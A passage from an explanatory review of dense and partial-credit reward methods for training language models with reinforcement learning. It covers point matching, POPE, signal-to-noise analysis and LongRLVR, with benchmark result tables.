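4. The segment's reward is the increase in that count.

If $\phi(s)$ is the number of points in prefix $s$, a segment that leads from $s_{k-1}$ to $s_k$ earns

$$r_k = \phi(s_k) - \phi(s_{k-1}).$$

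A valid line that reaches no new point earns nothing, whereas a grader that rewards correctness would give it credit. The model may also take a different route from the reference. When it reaches a later point, it gets credit for every earlier point that led only to that one, and a correct final answer earns credit for all the points.

The method lets a failed response keep its points, which breaks the rule for potential-based rewards that these points be subtracted at the end. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are still the same as under outcome rewards if some policy always reaches the answer. Without such a policy, the best policies can differ. Suppose a model can choose between two approaches to a problem with 10 points. The cautious approach always earns 9 points but never reaches the answer. The risky approach solves the problem half the time, earning all 10 points, and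 otherwise earns 2. The cautious approach earns 9 points on average and the risky one only 6, although outcome rewards would favour the risky one.

The proof is also about the total reward for a response. In the segment-level version that their theory covers, each segment gets credit only for the points reached within it, so a segment that helps the response reach a later point gets no credit for that point.

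### How fast the signal fades

Fu and colleagues also calculate the signal-to-noise ratio of the update, which is the size of its average divided by its standard deviation. They assume that the answer requires all $n$ points of a solution, and that the model reaches each point with probability $p$ once it has reached that point's prerequisites.

With outcome rewards, a response succeeds with probability $p^n$ and otherwise contributes nothing. The average update is therefore proportional to $p^n$, while its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of $p^n$. This gives

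$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \propto \frac{p^n}{\sqrt{p^n}} = p^{n/2}.$$

Averaging over $N$ responses improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so the number of responses needed grows as $1/p^n$, which is also the average number it takes to get one success.

Rewards for individual points remove the exponential decline. The table shows how the ratio changes with $n$ in two extreme cases.

| Reward | Points independent of one another | Each point depends on the one before |
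|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{n/2}$ |
| Share of points reached, same weight on all tokens | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Points credited to the segment that reached them | $\sqrt n$ | constant |

The ratio grows when the points are independent because each one provides its own signal, much as $n$ short problems would. In a chain, the model rarely gets far enough to learn about the later points.

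The calculation doesn't subtract the average reward as a baseline. Doing so would raise the middle entry for independent points from $1/\sqrt n$ to a constant, so the theorem overstates the benefit of segment-level credit over GRPO in that case. For a long solution, the average outcome reward is close to zero, so subtracting it would hardly change the first row, and the exponential penalty for outcome rewards would remain.

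Fu and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks where a program could check every point. One was to solve several independent arithmetic puzzles, and the other was to perform a series of operations on a matrix. On both tasks, segment-level matching's lead over outcome rewards grew with the number of points, though more slowly for the matrix operations, as the theory predicts.

### Where point matching helped, and where it did not

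A third task, GSM-Infinite, uses generated word problems that require a chosen number of operations, so it is closer to ordinary mathematical reasoning. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B separately at each difficulty, with 400 million training tokens per run and at most about 4,000 tokens per response. They compared point matching with a grader that scored the correctness of each segment and with two other methods that use the reference solution, Verifree and self-distillation. Verifree rewards reasoning that makes the reference solution more probable. In self-distillation, a copy of the model with the solution in its prompt acts as a token-by-token teacher.

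| Training | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome rewards | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Verifree | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Self-distillation | 28.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Step grader | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, same weight on all tokens | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Outcome rewards beat segment-level matching by 3.2 points at 8 operations, but matching scored about five times as high as outcome rewards at 16. Access to a reference solution can't by itself explain matching's advantage at 16, since Verifree and self-distillation had one too. The comparison with the step grader is less controlled. Both methods used the same Gemini model as a judge, but the step grader was given each segment without the earlier text, while the matching judge was given everything up to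 that point.

Groups with no correct responses don't fully explain why outcome rewards failed at 16 operations. If every problem had the starting success rate of 5.6%, about 60% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one correct response. The untrained model did equally well at 16 and 24 operations, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The answers in the paper's examples are small whole numbers, which are easy to guess, and rewarding a guess doesn't teach a model to carry out 16 operations.

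Point matching also depended on the outcome reward, which Fu and colleagues added to every segment's reward in this test. Without it, accuracy at 24 operations dropped from 19.1% to 6.3%, little better than no training. They found that the outcome reward helped the model learn to format its answers and finish within the limit. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation lowered accuracy to 7.1%. Their ablation doesn't include a run that used only outcome rewards with the settings chosen for point matching, so some of point matching's lead may come from those settings.

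The results on real mathematics problems were mixed. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens and tested it with up to about 16,000. The reference solutions came from Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems and on two competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Training | Held-out problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 51.0% | 34.6% |
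| Outcome rewards | 44.1% | 56.0% | 35.4% |
| Verifree | 46.1% | 56.9% | 35.8% |
| Step grader | 45.1% | 54.2% | 36.7% |
| Point matching | 45.9% | 53.5% | 37.9% |

Matching scored highest on HMMT but 2.5 points below outcome rewards on AIME. Both differences are small, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. The model already solved many of these problems, so there was less need for partial credit. Training the model to copy the reference solutions did much worse, cutting its AIME score to 9.8%. The references contained only finished solutions, without the long exploratory reasoning that the model normally writes.

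### Starting from part of the solution

*POPE* (2026), as Fu and colleagues describe it, puts the beginning of a reference solution in the prompt and asks the model to continue from there. In their version, half of the prompts in each batch contain such an opening and the other half contain only the problem.

In the integral example, suppose the model never finds the right substitution but completes the computation correctly 80% of the time once it has it. Every response to the problem alone then fails. If the prompt supplies the substitution, most groups contain both successes and failures, so GRPO can improve the computation. But the substitution is now part of the prompt, and training doesn't update the model on prompt tokens. The model can only learn to choose the substitution indirectly, if practice on the rest of the solution carries over to the complete problem.

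Fu and colleagues compared POPE with point matching on 382 problems from POPE's hard set. The base model had failed all of them in 16 attempts but could solve them at least occasionally after reading ten paragraphs of a solution. The table shows accuracy after training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and testing it with a limit of about 16,000.

| Training | One attempt | At least one success in eight |
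|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome rewards | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Step grader | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Point matching without credit for skipped points | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The model learned nothing from outcome rewards, under which only about 0.2% of responses were usable for training, compared with about 95% under point matching. Even after training with point matching, the model failed more than 96% of the time when given one attempt. Fu and colleagues describe no separate test problems for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the improvement carries over to new problems.

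POPE may have had a disadvantage. The problems were chosen because the model could succeed when given the first ten paragraphs of the solution, but the POPE run supplied only the first paragraph. The average success rate during training was 1.3%, even though half of the prompts included that paragraph. Longer openings might have produced many more groups with a learning signal.

Fu and colleagues also trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Matching then scored 3.9% with one attempt, slightly better than after training with 4,000 tokens, but only 12.5% with eight attempts. Responses became shorter, and the model tended to guess an answer early. The researchers suspect the higher limit made success just possible, which encouraged quick guesses. With 4,000 tokens, the model never succeeded, so all its reward came from intermediate points. They expect this problem to disappear when the limit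 leaves ample room for complete solutions, but they haven't tested this on hard mathematics. They also list small models and datasets as limitations.

### Why dense rewards failed in one study and worked in the other

VinePPO only redistributes information from outcomes, and on the hard graphs the outcomes contained none. Point matching adds outside information by identifying intermediate results that lead towards the answer, so it can distinguish between two failed responses when one got further.

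The progress rewards with stronger helpers complicate this explanation. Those helpers could solve the graphs, so their scores also added outside information, yet training failed. Outside information evidently isn't enough if it rewards the wrong behaviour or the model can't act on it. Point matching has a similar limit because the model must sometimes reach the next point by itself. If the first point is a substitution the model never tries, the reward stays at zero too.

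Neither team tested the other's remedy. Fu and colleagues trained on each GSM-Infinite difficulty separately, so their results don't show whether adding 8-operation problems would have been enough for the model to learn 16-operation ones. Prakash and Buvanesh didn't reward partial paths through their graphs, although each correct node would have been a natural place to give partial credit.

The choice of remedy also depends on the available data. Using easier problems requires only known answers, whereas point matching and POPE require a worked solution to each problem. Point matching also needs a reliable judge. To choose the judge's prompt, Fu and colleagues gave the policy increasingly long openings of reference solutions and measured how often it finished correctly. A good judge's scores should rise with this success rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.856 with the chosen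 prompt and 0.768 with a standard grading prompt (1 means identical ordering).

### Finding evidence in long documents

Outcome rewards can also fail to teach one part of a task while still rewarding another. In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) trained models to answer questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. A model had to find the relevant passages and then use them to answer. When the reward depended only on the answer, the share of relevant passages that the models found soon stopped rising, and so did answer accuracy.

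Their analysis treats the selection of each passage as a yes-or-no choice. If the model selects a necessary passage $j$ with probability $q_j$, the outcome reward pushes it to select that passage more often with a strength of at most

$$q_j(1-q_j)\,\bar\delta_j\,\Pr(E_j).$$

Here $\bar\delta_j$ is the most that the passage can add to the reward, and $E_j$ is the event that the model has also selected the other passages that make it useful. Suppose an answer needs five passages and the model selects each one independently 20% of the time. For any one passage, the model selects all four others in only 0.16% of responses, so the push towards selecting that passage is 625 times weaker than if the model always selected the others.

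LongRLVR therefore asks the model to list the passages it uses before it answers, and adds a reward for how well this list matches the known evidence. The reward uses an F-score, which combines the share of relevant passages that the model lists with the share of listed passages that are relevant. Rewarding only the first share would encourage the model to list everything. The model gets most of this reward only if its answer is also correct.

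The training data consisted of 46,000 questions that a larger Qwen model had written, along with the passages needed to answer them. The table shows average scores on three tests of long-document reasoning.

| Model | Test | Before training | Outcome rewards | LongRLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | RULER-QA | 62.8% | 67.8% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LongBench v2 | 30.4% | 32.4% | 36.2% |
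| Llama-3.1-8B | LongReason | 49.3% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | RULER-QA | 75.2% | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | LongBench v2 | 40.2% | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | LongReason | 73.6% | 72.3% | 78.4% |

On the larger model, outcome rewards slightly lowered all three scores, while LongRLVR raised them by 4.9 to 13.7 points. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, a reward for evidence alone quickly improved the selection of passages and at first raised the LongBench v2 score, but that score later fell because nothing rewarded a correct answer.

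Removing the hardest questions from LongRLVR's training data lowered the model's LongBench v2 score from 38.6% to 35.8%. This suggests that hard problems can help training when the reward gives credit for partial progress, whereas DAPO discards them when every sampled answer is wrong.

Agents that work over many turns face an even longer horizon, because a single final reward may have to cover many searches, clicks and other actions, each with its own reasoning. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that assigning credit more finely raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate by 7.7 points over GRPO on simulated web shopping and by 13.8 points on simulated household tasks.
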